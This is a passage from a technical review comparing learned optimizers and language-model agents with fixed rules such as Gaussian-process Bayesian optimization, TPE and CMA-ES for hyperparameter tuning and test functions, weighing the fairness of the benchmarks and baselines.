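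The improvement from 13.46 to 13.93 comes from prior knowledge, which a fixed rule can also use, though irrelevant data can reduce accuracy. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tests, the task was to learn a function of one variable using data on five other functions. A Gaussian process that pooled all the data became less accurate as more of the five were irrelevant, and so did a version that estimated how closely each function was related to the target. IMBUE's accuracy barely changed. A laboratory could add a similar filter and keep its fixed rule, because the filter only determines which past data to rely on, and the rule would still choose the next experiment.

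## Recorded tuning tasks: optimizers trained on past problems

Foster and colleagues trained their networks to gain information. Laboratories more often want to find the best option, and researchers have trained policies for that goal too, mostly on tuning the hyperparameters of machine-learning programs. Hyperparameters are the settings a person chooses before the program starts to learn, such as the number of trees in a random forest. Each trial runs the program with one combination of settings and measures its accuracy. People have logged millions of these trials, so policies for tuning can learn from a large stock of past campaigns, which few laboratories have.

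### Tables in place of experiments

*HPO-B* (Pineda Arango, Wistuba and colleagues, 2021) is a widely used replay benchmark built from 6.4 million results on OpenML, a public repository of machine-learning experiments. Each task pairs a dataset with a search space, which is the list of settings that one learning algorithm offers. The task has a table of the settings people tried and the accuracy they got, and the optimizer picks one row per trial.

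The version for trained optimizers has 16 search spaces. In each, about 80% of the datasets are for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. An optimizer might train on random-forest results from 60 datasets and then tune random forests on 7 new ones. Each test campaign starts from five given combinations of settings and continues for 100 trials. The score is normalized regret, which is simple regret divided by the gap between the best and worst accuracies in the table. If accuracies run from 60% to 90% and the optimizer has found 87%, the regret is 0.1. If they run from 89% to 90%, a regret of 0.1 means a tenth of a percentage point, so a clear advantage on this score can matter very little in practice.

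### What each design learns

A trained model can replace the surrogate, the acquisition function or both. *Meta-Learning Acquisition Functions for Transfer Learning in Bayesian Optimization* (Volpp, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2019) replaces only the acquisition function. In its system, MetaBO, a Gaussian process still makes the predictions, and a neural network scores each candidate from its predicted mean and uncertainty, along with features such as the budget. *IQS-BO* (2026) points out that the network receives only the Gaussian process's summary of the results, not the results themselves. The network is trained on related problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards choices that lead to good results.

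In *Towards Learning Universal Hyperparameter Optimizers with Transformers*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2022) trained OptFormer, a transformer (the type of network behind language models), to continue tuning logs written out as text. According to the newsletter dblalock (2022), the logs came from 750,000 past runs of Google's internal tuning service. OptFormer learned to imitate at least seven tuning methods. It also predicts the result of a proposed setting and how uncertain that prediction is, and Chen and colleagues used those predictions to improve its choices.

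Maraval, Grosnit and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Meta-Bayesian Optimisation with Transformer Neural Processes*, trained the prediction and the selection together. Their neural acquisition process (NAP) takes the history and a set of candidates and outputs a score for each, with no Gaussian process in between. Reward alone gives such a network little to learn from, because it rises only when a trial beats all earlier ones. While the network still chooses at random, trial $t$ is the best so far with probability $1/t$, so a campaign of $T$ trials contains on average

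$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{T} \approx \ln T + 0.58$$

such trials. That is 3.8 in the 24-trial campaigns that Maraval and colleagues used for training. They therefore also trained the network to predict the results of untried settings, which gives it something to learn from every recorded result.

Unlike MetaBO, which learns the acquisition rule, *PFNs4BO* (Müller, Feurer and colleagues, 2023) uses a trained network as the surrogate and ordinary expected improvement to choose experiments. The network is trained on millions of artificial datasets drawn from a prior that the researchers wrote. Past tuning results enter only through the settings of that prior, which the researchers picked using seven HPO-B search spaces. They tested on the other nine.

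The studies show most margins as plotted curves, so the table gives the direction of each result. HEBO is a Gaussian-process optimizer that won a public competition, and Vizier is Google's optimizer.

| Optimizer | Learned in advance | Kept from Bayesian optimization | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaBO | Acquisition function | Gaussian-process surrogate | Clearly ahead of expected improvement on mathematical test functions, most of all in early trials |
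| OptFormer | Predictions and proposals | An acquisition step, in the improved version | Ahead of Vizier |
| NAP | Predictions and scores together | Running the top-scored candidate | Ahead of a Gaussian process with expected improvement on HPO-B and three other families of problems |
| PFNs4BO | Surrogate | Expected improvement | Ahead of HEBO on HPO-B and on tuning large neural networks; level or slightly behind on a third benchmark, Bayesmark |

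The OptFormer result comes from the conference poster by Chen and colleagues, and it concerns the version with the added acquisition step.

Müller and colleagues also compared the Gaussian process and the network using the same prior. On 1,000 artificial problems with one variable, the network found the better result in 239, the Gaussian process in 206, and they tied in 555. With ten variables, the network did better in 171, the Gaussian process in 169, and they tied in 660. Replacing a Gaussian process with a network therefore changes little when the prior is the same. PFNs4BO's lead on real tuning tasks probably comes from different assumptions, such as a prior in which 30% of the variables have no effect. Such a prior is hard to express in a kernel.

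On Bayesmark, the starting point mattered more than the surrogate. The best PFNs4BO network matched HEBO or did slightly worse with the usual spread-out starting points. It was clearly ahead of everything else when it started from a single trial in the lower corner of the search space, a start that any optimizer could use.

### What the baseline knew

A trained optimizer may beat an untrained one simply because it has more information about the problem. To reduce this advantage, Maraval and colleagues fitted their baseline's kernel parameters to the same past tasks that NAP trained on, so the Gaussian process began each test with a good estimate of how quickly accuracy changes as the settings change. But a kernel doesn't encode which settings usually work well. The mean function does that, and *IQS-BO* describes another method, HyperBO, as learning both the mean function and the kernel from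 past tasks. NAP could learn from the data both how quickly accuracy changes and which settings usually work well, so its margin over this baseline still partly reflects unequal information.

Volpp and colleagues also compared MetaBO with a fairer baseline, the transfer acquisition function framework (TAF), which combines surrogates fitted to earlier tasks. MetaBO outperformed TAF over wide ranges of the budget, but its advantage was less clear than over plain expected improvement.

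PFNs4BO performed much better on a benchmark of 18 tasks in tuning large neural networks when Müller and colleagues gave it prior knowledge of roughly where good settings lie. They derived this hint from the best settings of all 18 tasks, including the ones they tested on, so the measured improvement is an optimistic estimate. They note that earlier work had already built such hints into conventional acquisition functions.

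A baseline can also lose because the benchmark puts some hyperparameters on the wrong scale. Müller and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the hyperparameters in HPO-B should be on a logarithmic scale but are not. If a learning rate runs from 0.0001 to 1 on a linear scale, all values below 0.01 occupy about 1% of the range, and a plain Gaussian process treats them as nearly identical. PFNs4BO rescaled the variables during its HPO-B campaigns, as HEBO does by design. The plain Gaussian process had no such correction, so the comparison with HEBO is more informative.

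### How closely the tests resemble the training

The held-out tasks in HPO-B use new datasets but the same settings with the same ranges. MetaBO's test functions were even closer to its training problems, since they were copies of one function, shifted by at most 0.1 along each axis and rescaled by at most 10%. If each variable runs from 0 to 1, a selector that has stored the original optimum's location needs to search only a fifth of each axis, or 0.8% of the volume with three variables.

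NAP needs a new network for every search space. Maraval and colleagues tested it on six search spaces from HPO-B, favoring those with little data, and in four of these the test tables average only 257 to 300 rows. With five starting points and 100 trials, an optimizer evaluates more than a third of such a table, so random search would find the best row in more than a third of campaigns. Differences late in these campaigns are therefore hard to interpret. The other three families of problems test NAP better: tuning 135 settings of a solver for optimization problems, designing antibody fragments in a simulator, and choosing sequences of steps that simplify a circuit. NAP led on all three and, on the solver, reached low regret about ten times faster than FSBO, a method that transfers knowledge through its surrogate. Here too, though, the training and test tasks shared the same settings.

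OptFormer reads a description of the settings, so it can in principle work across different search spaces. It was trained on over 3 million recorded points, compared with about 80,000 for NAP, but the two had statistically similar regret after 100 trials on HPO-B.

Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between search spaces more thoroughly in *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*. They ran six optimizers on 3,095 tasks, for a total of 557,100 campaigns, and trained OptFormer-style models on the logs. The models came close to the original optimizers on new tasks and some new search spaces. They followed the originals less closely on a new family of time-series problems but reached comparable final results. The match was weaker on unfamiliar mathematical functions.

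Few laboratories could assemble the training data. The smallest training set in HPO-B has 1,433 results from 20 datasets. Yu and colleagues quote hundreds to thousands of dollars per trial for materials research, so that many trials would cost at least $143,000. Every campaign in the set would also need to vary the same experimental variables. The approach suits a facility that repeats similar campaigns for years better than one that starts on a new class of material.

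### Newer optimizers of both kinds

The 2019 to 2023 comparisons used the classical optimizers of their time, and some of these have since improved. Expected improvement has a numerical weakness that a variant called LogEI fixes. In the notation of the earlier formula,

$$\log \mathrm{EI}(x) = \log \sigma(x) + \log\left[\varphi(z) + z\,\Phi(z)\right]$$

The software computes the second logarithm directly, without first computing the tiny number inside it. At a candidate whose predicted result lies 40 standard deviations below the best so far, ordinary software rounds expected improvement to zero, while the second logarithm is about −808. Where expected improvement is zero over a whole region, a program that climbs its slope has no direction to follow, but LogEI still has a usable slope there. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) cites evidence that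 LogEI performs significantly better than ordinary expected improvement. A materials study, *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026), uses LogEI as its selection rule.

LogEI would change little on HPO-B, however, because the software can score every row of the table without using a slope, and taking a logarithm doesn't change the ranking. It could narrow a trained optimizer's lead only where the settings vary continuously.

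Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm*, describe considerable improvements to Vizier over several years and report robust results against established industry optimizers. OptFormer's lead over Vizier dates from 2022 and may not hold against this version, but the comparison with other industry optimizers doesn't show whether it does.

Klein and colleagues' models imitate existing optimizers, and they state that such models are "bounded by the performance of the original optimizers." Outperforming those optimizers would take additional training toward better results. An imitating model can save computing time, but it gives a laboratory no reason to abandon the rule it copies, because the time saved is small. In the solver-tuning test of Maraval and colleagues, the Gaussian process used almost ten minutes of computing in a campaign whose trials took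 25 days.

Other work starts from a pretrained surrogate. *None To Optima in Few Shots* (2025) builds on the PFNs4BO code. In *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a small selector on the internal representation of a network pretrained to predict missing values in tables. They report that this system, POLAR, substantially outperforms a greedy acquisition rule applied to the same network and needs up to 100 times fewer task-specific training samples than earlier trained policies.

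### Transferred knowledge or a learned selection step

Pineda Arango and colleagues compared two optimizers with the same acquisition function and the same surrogate, a Gaussian process whose kernel contains a neural network. In FSBO, the network's weights came from training on past tasks, while in the other optimizer they started at random. FSBO did much better, and since both optimizers chose settings by the same rule, this gain came entirely from past data. FSBO's average rank was also significantly better than that of every other method in the comparison.

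Maraval and colleagues instead compared NAP with a baseline trained on the same past tasks. This baseline, NP-EI, trains a similar network only to predict, and uses expected improvement to choose what to try next. NAP had lower regret than NP-EI in tuning a popular tree-based program, with 20 tasks for training and 15 for testing, and it also beat NP-EI on the solver. These results are the best evidence in these studies that learning the selection step helps beyond learning to predict from past tasks.

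The reward also changes the weights that NAP uses for prediction, so comparing NAP with NP-EI doesn't cleanly separate selection from prediction. In another version, Maraval and colleagues trained the predictive part first, froze it and then trained only the selection. They conclude that training both together works better. Some of NAP's lead over NP-EI may therefore come from a better internal representation. Comparing the frozen version with NP-EI would isolate the selection step, but they draw no conclusion from that comparison.

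When the goal is to find the best result, POLAR's training rewards each choice for its immediate improvement over the previous best. Huang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't the full objective for planning ahead. Expected improvement estimates the same quantity from the surrogate's predictions. If the learned selector does better than expected improvement, a likely reason is that it corrects for errors in those predictions. A laboratory could try to get the same benefit by recalibrating the surrogate and still using expected improvement.

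Most of the gain that can be attributed to a cause in these studies comes from knowledge transferred from past problems, and FSBO shows that a fixed acquisition rule can use that knowledge. A learned selection step seems to add more when a laboratory has many past campaigns on the same variables, but how much more is uncertain because the classical baselines were either older methods or made less use of the past data. A laboratory that keeps a fixed rule and fits its surrogate to earlier campaigns should therefore lose less than the published margins over an ordinary Gaussian process suggest.

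## Live model training: language-model agents as tuners

OptFormer and NAP learned to tune from large collections of logged trials. A general language model may not need such logs, because its training text probably includes papers, manuals and online discussions about tuning. Since 2024 several groups have tested language models as tuners, mostly by training a model in every trial instead of looking up a stored result.

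### A language model inside the Bayesian loop

Liu, Astorga and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization*, built LLAMBO, a version of Bayesian optimization in which GPT-3.5 replaces three components. The first component chooses the starting points. GPT-3.5 is given a description of the program, its hyperparameters and the dataset, and suggests five combinations of hyperparameter values to try.

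The second is the surrogate, where the language model receives the past trials as text and predicts the score of a new combination. The software repeats the question with the past trials in a different order each time, then uses the mean of the answers as the prediction and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. Without the shuffling, the answers varied too little, so the estimated uncertainty was too small.

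The third is the step that generates candidates. The software sets a target score and asks for a combination that would reach it. If lower scores are better, the target is

$$s' = s_{\min} - \alpha\,(s_{\max} - s_{\min})$$

where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the best and worst scores so far. If the error rates so far run from 10% to 30%, $\alpha = -0.2$ gives a target of 14%, and $\alpha = 0.01$ gives 9.8%, slightly better than any result yet. Targets beyond the best result gave worse candidates on average, so Liu and colleagues used −0.2 when they compared LLAMBO's candidates with those of other methods.

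Expected improvement, a fixed rule, then picks one candidate for each trial, but the language model supplies both the candidates and the numbers that the rule uses to rank them.

Liu and colleagues tested LLAMBO on 50 tasks, each pairing a small machine-learning program with one of ten datasets. Over 25 trials it had lower average regret than four standard optimizers that started from the same five random points, and its lead was largest early on. LLAMBO's language model, GPT-3.5, could have memorized good settings for the five public datasets, but LLAMBO also led on the other five, which were private or synthetic. Removing the problem description and renaming the hyperparameters $X_1$, $X_2$ and so on made its predictions worse, so prior knowledge contributed a good deal.

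Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of: Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization*, repeated the component tests with an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. The suggested starting points again lowered early regret, and the candidates were again better than those of the standard methods. Liu and colleagues had found the surrogate's predictions more accurate than those of a Gaussian process or SMAC, an optimizer whose surrogate is a random forest, but in the reproduction they were less accurate than both and too confident. Two smaller language models often returned malformed answers, and their predictions were unrelated to the results. Rychert and colleagues published no results for the complete LLAMBO loop, so their study doesn't show whether the loop still beats standard optimizers.

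A fixed rule can use both components that the evidence supported. For example, Liu and colleagues gave the starting points to an ordinary Gaussian-process optimizer and to another standard method.

### Nine methods on one training task

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on a more realistic task. The comparison used autoresearch, a project by Andrej Karpathy in which a language-model agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a much smaller language model of about 50 million parameters. Each trial trains the small model for five minutes on one GPU. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Every method started from Karpathy's settings, which score about 0.991, and had 24 hours of training time.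 The researchers ran each method with three random seeds.

Most of the methods could change only 14 hyperparameters, including the number of layers, the batch size and several learning rates. A script extracted all 14 from the training code, and Ferreira and colleagues set the allowed ranges by hand.

The four classical methods were random search, SMAC (described above), the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) and the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). TPE divides past trials into good and bad ones and proposes settings that are common among the good ones and rare among the bad. CMA-ES draws settings from a normal distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution toward those that did well. All four count as fixed rules because their procedures are written in advance, though none of them uses a Gaussian process.

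Four methods relied on a language model: two versions of LLAMBO, an agent that chose values for the 14 hyperparameters, and an agent that could rewrite the whole training script. The ninth, Centaur, combined CMA-ES with a language model. The main runs used the open model Qwen3.5 27B, and some used Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the mean best score, with the standard deviation over seeds, and the share of trials that ran out of GPU memory.

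| Method | Language model | Bits per byte (lower is better) | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Opus 4.6 | **0.9739** ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen 27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | none | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent | Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | none | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | none | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent | Qwen 27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
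| Code-editing agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| LLAMBO, as originally published | Qwen 27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | none | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | Qwen 27B | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings | Qwen 27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing narrows the gap to the classical methods but doesn't close it, even with Opus 4.6. Their data don't support the claim about Opus 4.6. It finished 0.0002 behind TPE, but each method's scores varied by about ten times that much from seed to seed. With three seeds, the two are tied, but TPE's lead of 0.0105 over random search is far too large to be luck.

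The agent limited to 14 settings did worse than random search and barely improved on its starting point. However, Ferreira and colleagues ran this agent on Qwen with step-by-step reasoning turned off and no tools, and they did not report results for it with Opus 4.6. So the study doesn't show whether a frontier model would lose to TPE when both choose from the same 14 settings, which would be the most direct comparison between a language model and a fixed rule.

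The 24 hours also exclude the time the language models took to answer. If Opus took a minute to write each new script, writing scripts for its roughly 300 trials would add five hours to the campaign. TPE needs almost no time between trials, so the omission favors the agents.

### Out-of-memory failures

Large models and large batches can exceed the GPU's memory and crash the program. Ferreira and colleagues gave crashed trials a score of 100 so that the optimizers would learn to avoid the settings that caused the crashes. They conclude that avoiding these failures mattered more than trying a wide range of settings.

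Failed trials wasted little time, since a crash took less than 30 seconds and the method could then start another trial. Random search ran 568 trials, of which about 250 succeeded, while TPE ran 317, of which about 282 succeeded. Random search therefore produced only about 11% fewer useful results than TPE, despite a failure rate of 56%. In a chemistry laboratory, where a failed synthesis can take as long as a successful one, the same failure rate would waste more than half the budget.

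The failure rate better indicates whether a method learned from its results. TPE and CMA-ES started with no information about memory, yet only 11% and 16% of their trials failed. The original version of LLAMBO had the failed trials and a warning about memory in its prompts, yet 48% of its trials failed. The Optuna version failed even more often, but it hides failed trials from the surrogate, so the language model isn't the only cause. Brunzema and colleagues note that most tuning agents work from text summaries of past trials, without a calibrated estimate of uncertainty, which might explain such results.

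A low failure rate isn't enough, though. The agent limited to 14 settings failed in only 1% of trials because it barely changed the settings from one trial to the next. The average distance between consecutive trials was 0.06 for this agent and 0.41 for TPE, with each numerical setting rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

### Centaur: CMA-ES with occasional suggestions

Centaur had the best average score. In each trial it goes through these steps:

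1. CMA-ES draws a proposal from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\sigma^2 C$. The mean is its current estimate of where good settings lie, the step size $\sigma$ controls how far from the mean it searches, and the matrix $C$ records which settings should change together.
2. On 30% of trials, chosen at random, the software sends the language model this proposal along with $\mu$, $\sigma$, $C$, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. The language model can keep the proposal or replace it.
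3. The GPU trains the small model with the chosen settings.
4. CMA-ES updates $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $C$ from the result, including when the language model chose the trial.

Qwen 27B replaced the CMA-ES proposal at every opportunity, and a version with 0.8 billion parameters did so 95% of the time. In effect, the language model chooses 30% of the trials, and because of step 4, its choices also change what CMA-ES proposes later.

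In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and long-range attention in every layer. The language model changed these to 64 and short-range attention, which uses less memory, and raised one of the learning rates. The result was the best so far in that run. GPUs work more efficiently with powers of two, but CMA-ES had no information about this. An engineer could supply it by restricting the batch size in the search space to powers of two.

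With Opus 4.6, Centaur led TPE by 0.0029, or about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three seeds each. A frontier model may not be necessary, since Centaur scored 0.9744 when the 0.8-billion-parameter model chose only 10% of the trials, though that result comes from only two seeds. Giving the language model more control worsened the scores. At 80% of trials, the small model scored 0.9849 and Qwen 27B scored 0.9902, both worse than CMA-ES alone.

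It isn't clear why the suggestions help. In the one run that Ferreira and colleagues analyzed in detail, the language model chose 88 of 275 trials and produced 6 of the 24 improvements. It found an improvement in 7% of its trials, compared with 10% for CMA-ES, so its trials were not better on average. They may instead have prevented CMA-ES from getting stuck. CMA-ES alone scored 0.9741 with its best seed and 0.9829 with its worst, and Centaur's scores varied much less between seeds. Occasional random jumps, or a short list of settings written by an engineer, might do the same. None of the nine methods tests either alternative, so the result shows that CMA-ES can be improved but not that a language model is needed to improve it.

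### Campaigns of five trials

*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 tasks from public research code, including image classification, forecasting and language-model training. Each campaign begins with a baseline run, after which the selector changes the settings only five times, whereas Ferreira and colleagues gave each method time for about 300 trials. To save computing, trials in *AgentHPOBench* use about 10% of the original training budget.

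The score compares the result $s$ with the baseline $b$ and the published result $a$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s - b}{a - b}$$

with values outside the range from −1 to 1 cut off at its ends. If the baseline accuracy is 80% and the published one 90%, reaching 84% scores 0.4. Huai and colleagues tested 12 language models, random search, TPE and a variant of BOHB, another standard optimizer. Their main ranking uses the result of the fifth trial, but they also report the best of the five. The table gives some of the results both ways.

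| Selector | Fifth trial | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | **0.407** | **0.469** |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.175 | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 0.195 |
| BOHB variant | 0.018 | 0.291 |
| Random search | −0.034 | 0.325 |
| TPE | −0.113 | 0.298 |

Scoring the fifth trial makes little sense for random search, since its last trial is another random draw. An agent can instead repeat a good setting once it finds one. On one task, Sonnet 4.6 reached 85.2% accuracy in its third trial and submitted the same settings twice more. Repeating them protected its score on the fifth trial but used up two chances to find something better. A laboratory normally keeps the best result, whichever trial produced it.

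With best-of-five scoring, only Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 remain ahead of random search. GPT-5.5's lead is 0.022, with a 95% interval from −0.116 to 0.156, so it could easily be zero. Sonnet's lead of 0.144 is more convincing, although Huai and colleagues ran each commercial model only once. Taking the best of five noisy results also slightly overstates performance, which helps random search more than an agent that repeats itself.

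In these campaigns, TPE had at most five results to learn from when it chose its last trial. Unlike the agents, it did not receive the task description, the training logs or the published result. The benchmark therefore mainly measures how well a selector can guess from prior knowledge and logs. Earlier results still helped somewhat. When Huai and colleagues hid them from Qwen3-32B, its score on the fifth trial fell from 0.148 to 0.052.

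### Most of the gain comes in the first round

*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) tested Opus 4.6 in a more favorable setup, where the agent can run commands and read training logs and validation results before it proposes a change. The software keeps the change only if the validation score improves. In three of Li's four tasks, the agent competes with classical methods at tuning settings. For each of these tasks, the table compares the mean of the agent's three runs with the best classical method.

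| Task | Opus 4.6 agent | Best classical method |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 16 settings | 85.2% after about 8 trials | Random search, 85.5% after 30 |
| Sentiment classifier, 8 settings | 92.4% after about 9 trials | TPE, 92.2% after 20 |
| Income predictor, 12 settings | 0.9314 after about 13 trials | CMA-ES, 0.9317 after 50 |

The first two rows give accuracy. The third gives the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model separates two classes and has a maximum of 1.

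The final scores are practically equal. The sentiment test set has 872 sentences, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points amounts to fewer than two sentences. Li emphasizes that the agent needed fewer trials, but that comparison counts the classical method's whole budget, and the classical method may have found its best settings well before the end. The agent was clearly better at avoiding very bad settings. On the image task, none of its trials produced a nearly useless classifier, compared with 60% of random search's trials and 33% of SMAC's.

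On all the tasks, most of the improvement came in the first round. Two of the three runs on the image task ended with exactly the same 16 settings, which suggests that the agent was mostly recalling good settings. Li acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish memorized settings from real optimization. The agent's prior knowledge also limited its search. On the income task, CMA-ES found an unusual combination of deep trees and extreme regularization settings that the agent didn't try in any of its runs.

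The agent did get some benefit from reading the logs. Li also tested a simpler language-model selector that received only past settings and scores, and it reached 0.9303 on the income task. The full agent noticed that one income class was about three times as common as the other and corrected for it, but the simpler selector missed this. Anyone can check the class balance before the campaign and set the range for TPE or CMA-ES accordingly. The gain from reading logs is harder to transfer to those methods when the logs reveal a problem nobody anticipated.

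These studies suggest that a strong language model helps most in the first few trials and that a good fixed rule can catch up in a longer campaign. But the studies differ as much in their models and working conditions as in their number of trials. Nobody has yet compared one frontier agent with TPE over the same 300 trials, with the same settings and logs available to both.

### Newer models

The strongest models in these comparisons are Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Nobody seems to have repeated Ferreira and colleagues' comparison with models released since mid-2026. The closest study, *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026), ran seven recent models on five optimization tasks, one of them hyperparameter tuning. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score (0.591), closely followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (0.584). No model led on every task, and some did well on one task but much worse on another.

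This comparison is only among language models, so it doesn't show whether any of them would now beat TPE. It does suggest that a more capable model won't reliably be a better optimizer. The same study found that the language model doesn't have to stay active for the whole campaign, which would make sense if it contributes mostly early on.

### Editing code changes the problem

The tie between TPE and the code-editing agent in Ferreira and colleagues' study came from two different problems. TPE chose 14 values. The agent could set the same values and also change the architecture, the optimizer or the training loop. Write $L^*_{14}$ for the lowest score that the 14 settings allow and $L^*_{\text{code}}$ for the lowest that any edit allows. Since the edits include every choice open to TPE,

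$$L^*_{\text{code}} \le L^*_{14}$$

The gap between the agent's final score and the best score available to it was therefore at least as large as the same gap for TPE. The agent may have searched less well than TPE and tied because it had better options.

Being able to edit code helped Qwen 27B, which scored 0.9814 with editing and 0.9904 when it could only choose the 14 settings. It did not help the 0.8-billion-parameter model, which scored about 0.991 either way. Editing also adds ways for a trial to fail. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, 87% to 94% of the trials failed, mostly because the edited script crashed.

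In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of nine agents improved the same small language model seven times by editing code. Some changes fitted more training steps into the five minutes, some made the model larger, and others helped it learn more from each step. TPE can make some of these changes by adjusting the batch size and the number of layers, but it cannot invent a new optimizer.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) compared a full agent with one that could only tune existing settings. The agent, Opus 4.6, worked on scientific machine-learning problems for 12 hours with eight GPUs. The restricted version could tune with random search and TPE but could not change the model's structure or the loss function, which defines what the model learns to minimize. On at least some of the problems, tuning alone achieved little of the full agent's gain, partly because half of the 20 starting points were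 already tuned, which left less for TPE to improve. But no rule for choosing values of the existing settings can find any gains that require a new loss function.

A fixed rule can choose among known options as well as an agent does and still get worse results, because the agent also creates new options. The equivalent in a chemistry laboratory would be an agent that adds a reagent or rewrites the protocol while the rule only adjusts temperatures and concentrations.

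Code editing is also harder to supervise. An engineer can automatically check 14 numbers against their allowed ranges, but in Ferreira and colleagues' set-up the agent writes a complete new training script for every trial, and someone would have to read it to find out what it does. An engineer could instead review each edit the agent proposes and add the approved ones to the search space as options that TPE can turn on or off. Each edit would then need only one review, and TPE, a fixed rule, would still choose the experiments. Ferreira and colleagues suggest a similar approach, pairing a code-editing agent with CMA-ES so that the search space grows during the campaign, but they have not tested it.

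## Artificial test functions: agents with and without a problem description

A language model has a lot of prior knowledge about learning rates, so when it tunes a training program, it is hard to tell whether it searches well or only starts from good values. Artificial functions can separate the two. The selector proposes values for the variables, and a computer calculates the result from a formula instead of running an experiment. Whoever writes the formula knows where the optimum is and decides how much information to give the selector. A selector that receives only the range of each variable has to rely on search. If it does better on the same formula when it also receives a description, such as the name of a chemical reaction, the improvement comes from prior knowledge.

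### Sara and its Bayesian backend

Brunzema and colleagues, a group at Meta, used this approach to test their agent Sara, which consults the Bayesian backend lenz but chooses each experiment itself. The backend fits a Gaussian process surrogate and by default uses a version of LogEI as its acquisition function. Sara can ask lenz for predictions and proposals, check how well the surrogate fits the results so far, and score its own ideas with the acquisition function. Sara's instructions require it to make the final choice, because without them it sometimes accepted every proposal from lenz, which amounts to ordinary Bayesian optimization.

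The comparison includes four other methods:

- Ax starts with five evenly spread points and then uses a Gaussian process with LogEI.
- LLAMBO here means a simplified version without expected improvement, in which a language model reads a table of past trials and names the next one.
- Centaur runs CMA-ES alone for ten trials, after which a language model proposes 30% of them.
- Sobol spreads points evenly and learns nothing from the results.

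All the language-model methods used Claude Opus 4.8 unless stated otherwise. Each method had the same number of experiments on a given problem, between 40 and 200, and ran with 10 random seeds.

Brunzema and colleagues disguised the standard test functions by rescaling every variable to run from 0 to 1 and moving the optimum by up to a quarter of each variable's range, using a different shift for each seed. Sara worked in a randomly named folder so that it could not identify the function from the files.

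### Results without a description

The table gives the median simple regret at the end of the campaign.

| Function (variables, experiments) | Sobol | Ax | LLAMBO | Centaur | Sara, Opus 4.8 | Sara, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin (2, 50) | 1.22 | 0.0006 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.0020 | **0.0000** |
| Hartmann (6, 100) | 1.22 | 0.012 | 1.08 | 0.28 | 0.011 | **0.004** |
| Ackley (10, 150) | 19.32 | 4.33 | 17.37 | 11.72 | 4.00 | **3.54** |
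| Ackley (20, 200) | 20.28 | 6.54 | 17.72 | 15.06 | 7.40 | **0.78** |

The Ackley function is a deep funnel covered in ripples. With its optimum at zero, the formula is

$$f(x) = -20\exp\left(-0.2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2}\right) - \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i \cos 2\pi x_i\right) + 20 + e$$

Far from the optimum, the surface is nearly flat, at a height of about 20. A regret of 4 means that a typical variable is within about 1 unit of its best value, on an axis that usually runs from −33 to 33. A regret of 17 means that it is roughly 8 to 10 units away, so LLAMBO had made little progress after 150 experiments.

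Sara with Opus 4.8 performed about as well as Ax. On the 10-variable Ackley function, the middle half of runs ended between 3.27 and 4.48 for Sara and between 4.19 and 4.50 for Ax. The similarity isn't surprising, since lenz and Ax use much the same surrogate and acquisition function. Letting the agent make the final choice neither hurt nor clearly helped here. Sara with GPT-5.5 did much better than Ax on the 20-variable function, though the model may have recognized the function, a problem discussed below.

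Other studies also found that language models search poorly when given only a list of results. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) tested three open models on problems that included 100 made-up functions of two variables. The models often moved in a nearly straight line, which either led quickly to a good point or committed them to a poor direction. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) used four standard functions and allowed 1,608 evaluations. CMA-ES averaged at least 0.986 out of 1 for 2, 5 and 10 variables. The language-model optimizers did substantially worse, and generally declined as the number of variables grew.

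### A separate agent for strategy

Almasi, Carbonati and Anahideh (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization*, tried to improve the search by dividing the work between two agents, both running on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The strategy agent reads the history and assigns weights to four aims:

- exploitation, staying close to the best results so far
- informativeness, trying unexplored regions
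- diversity, spreading experiments evenly
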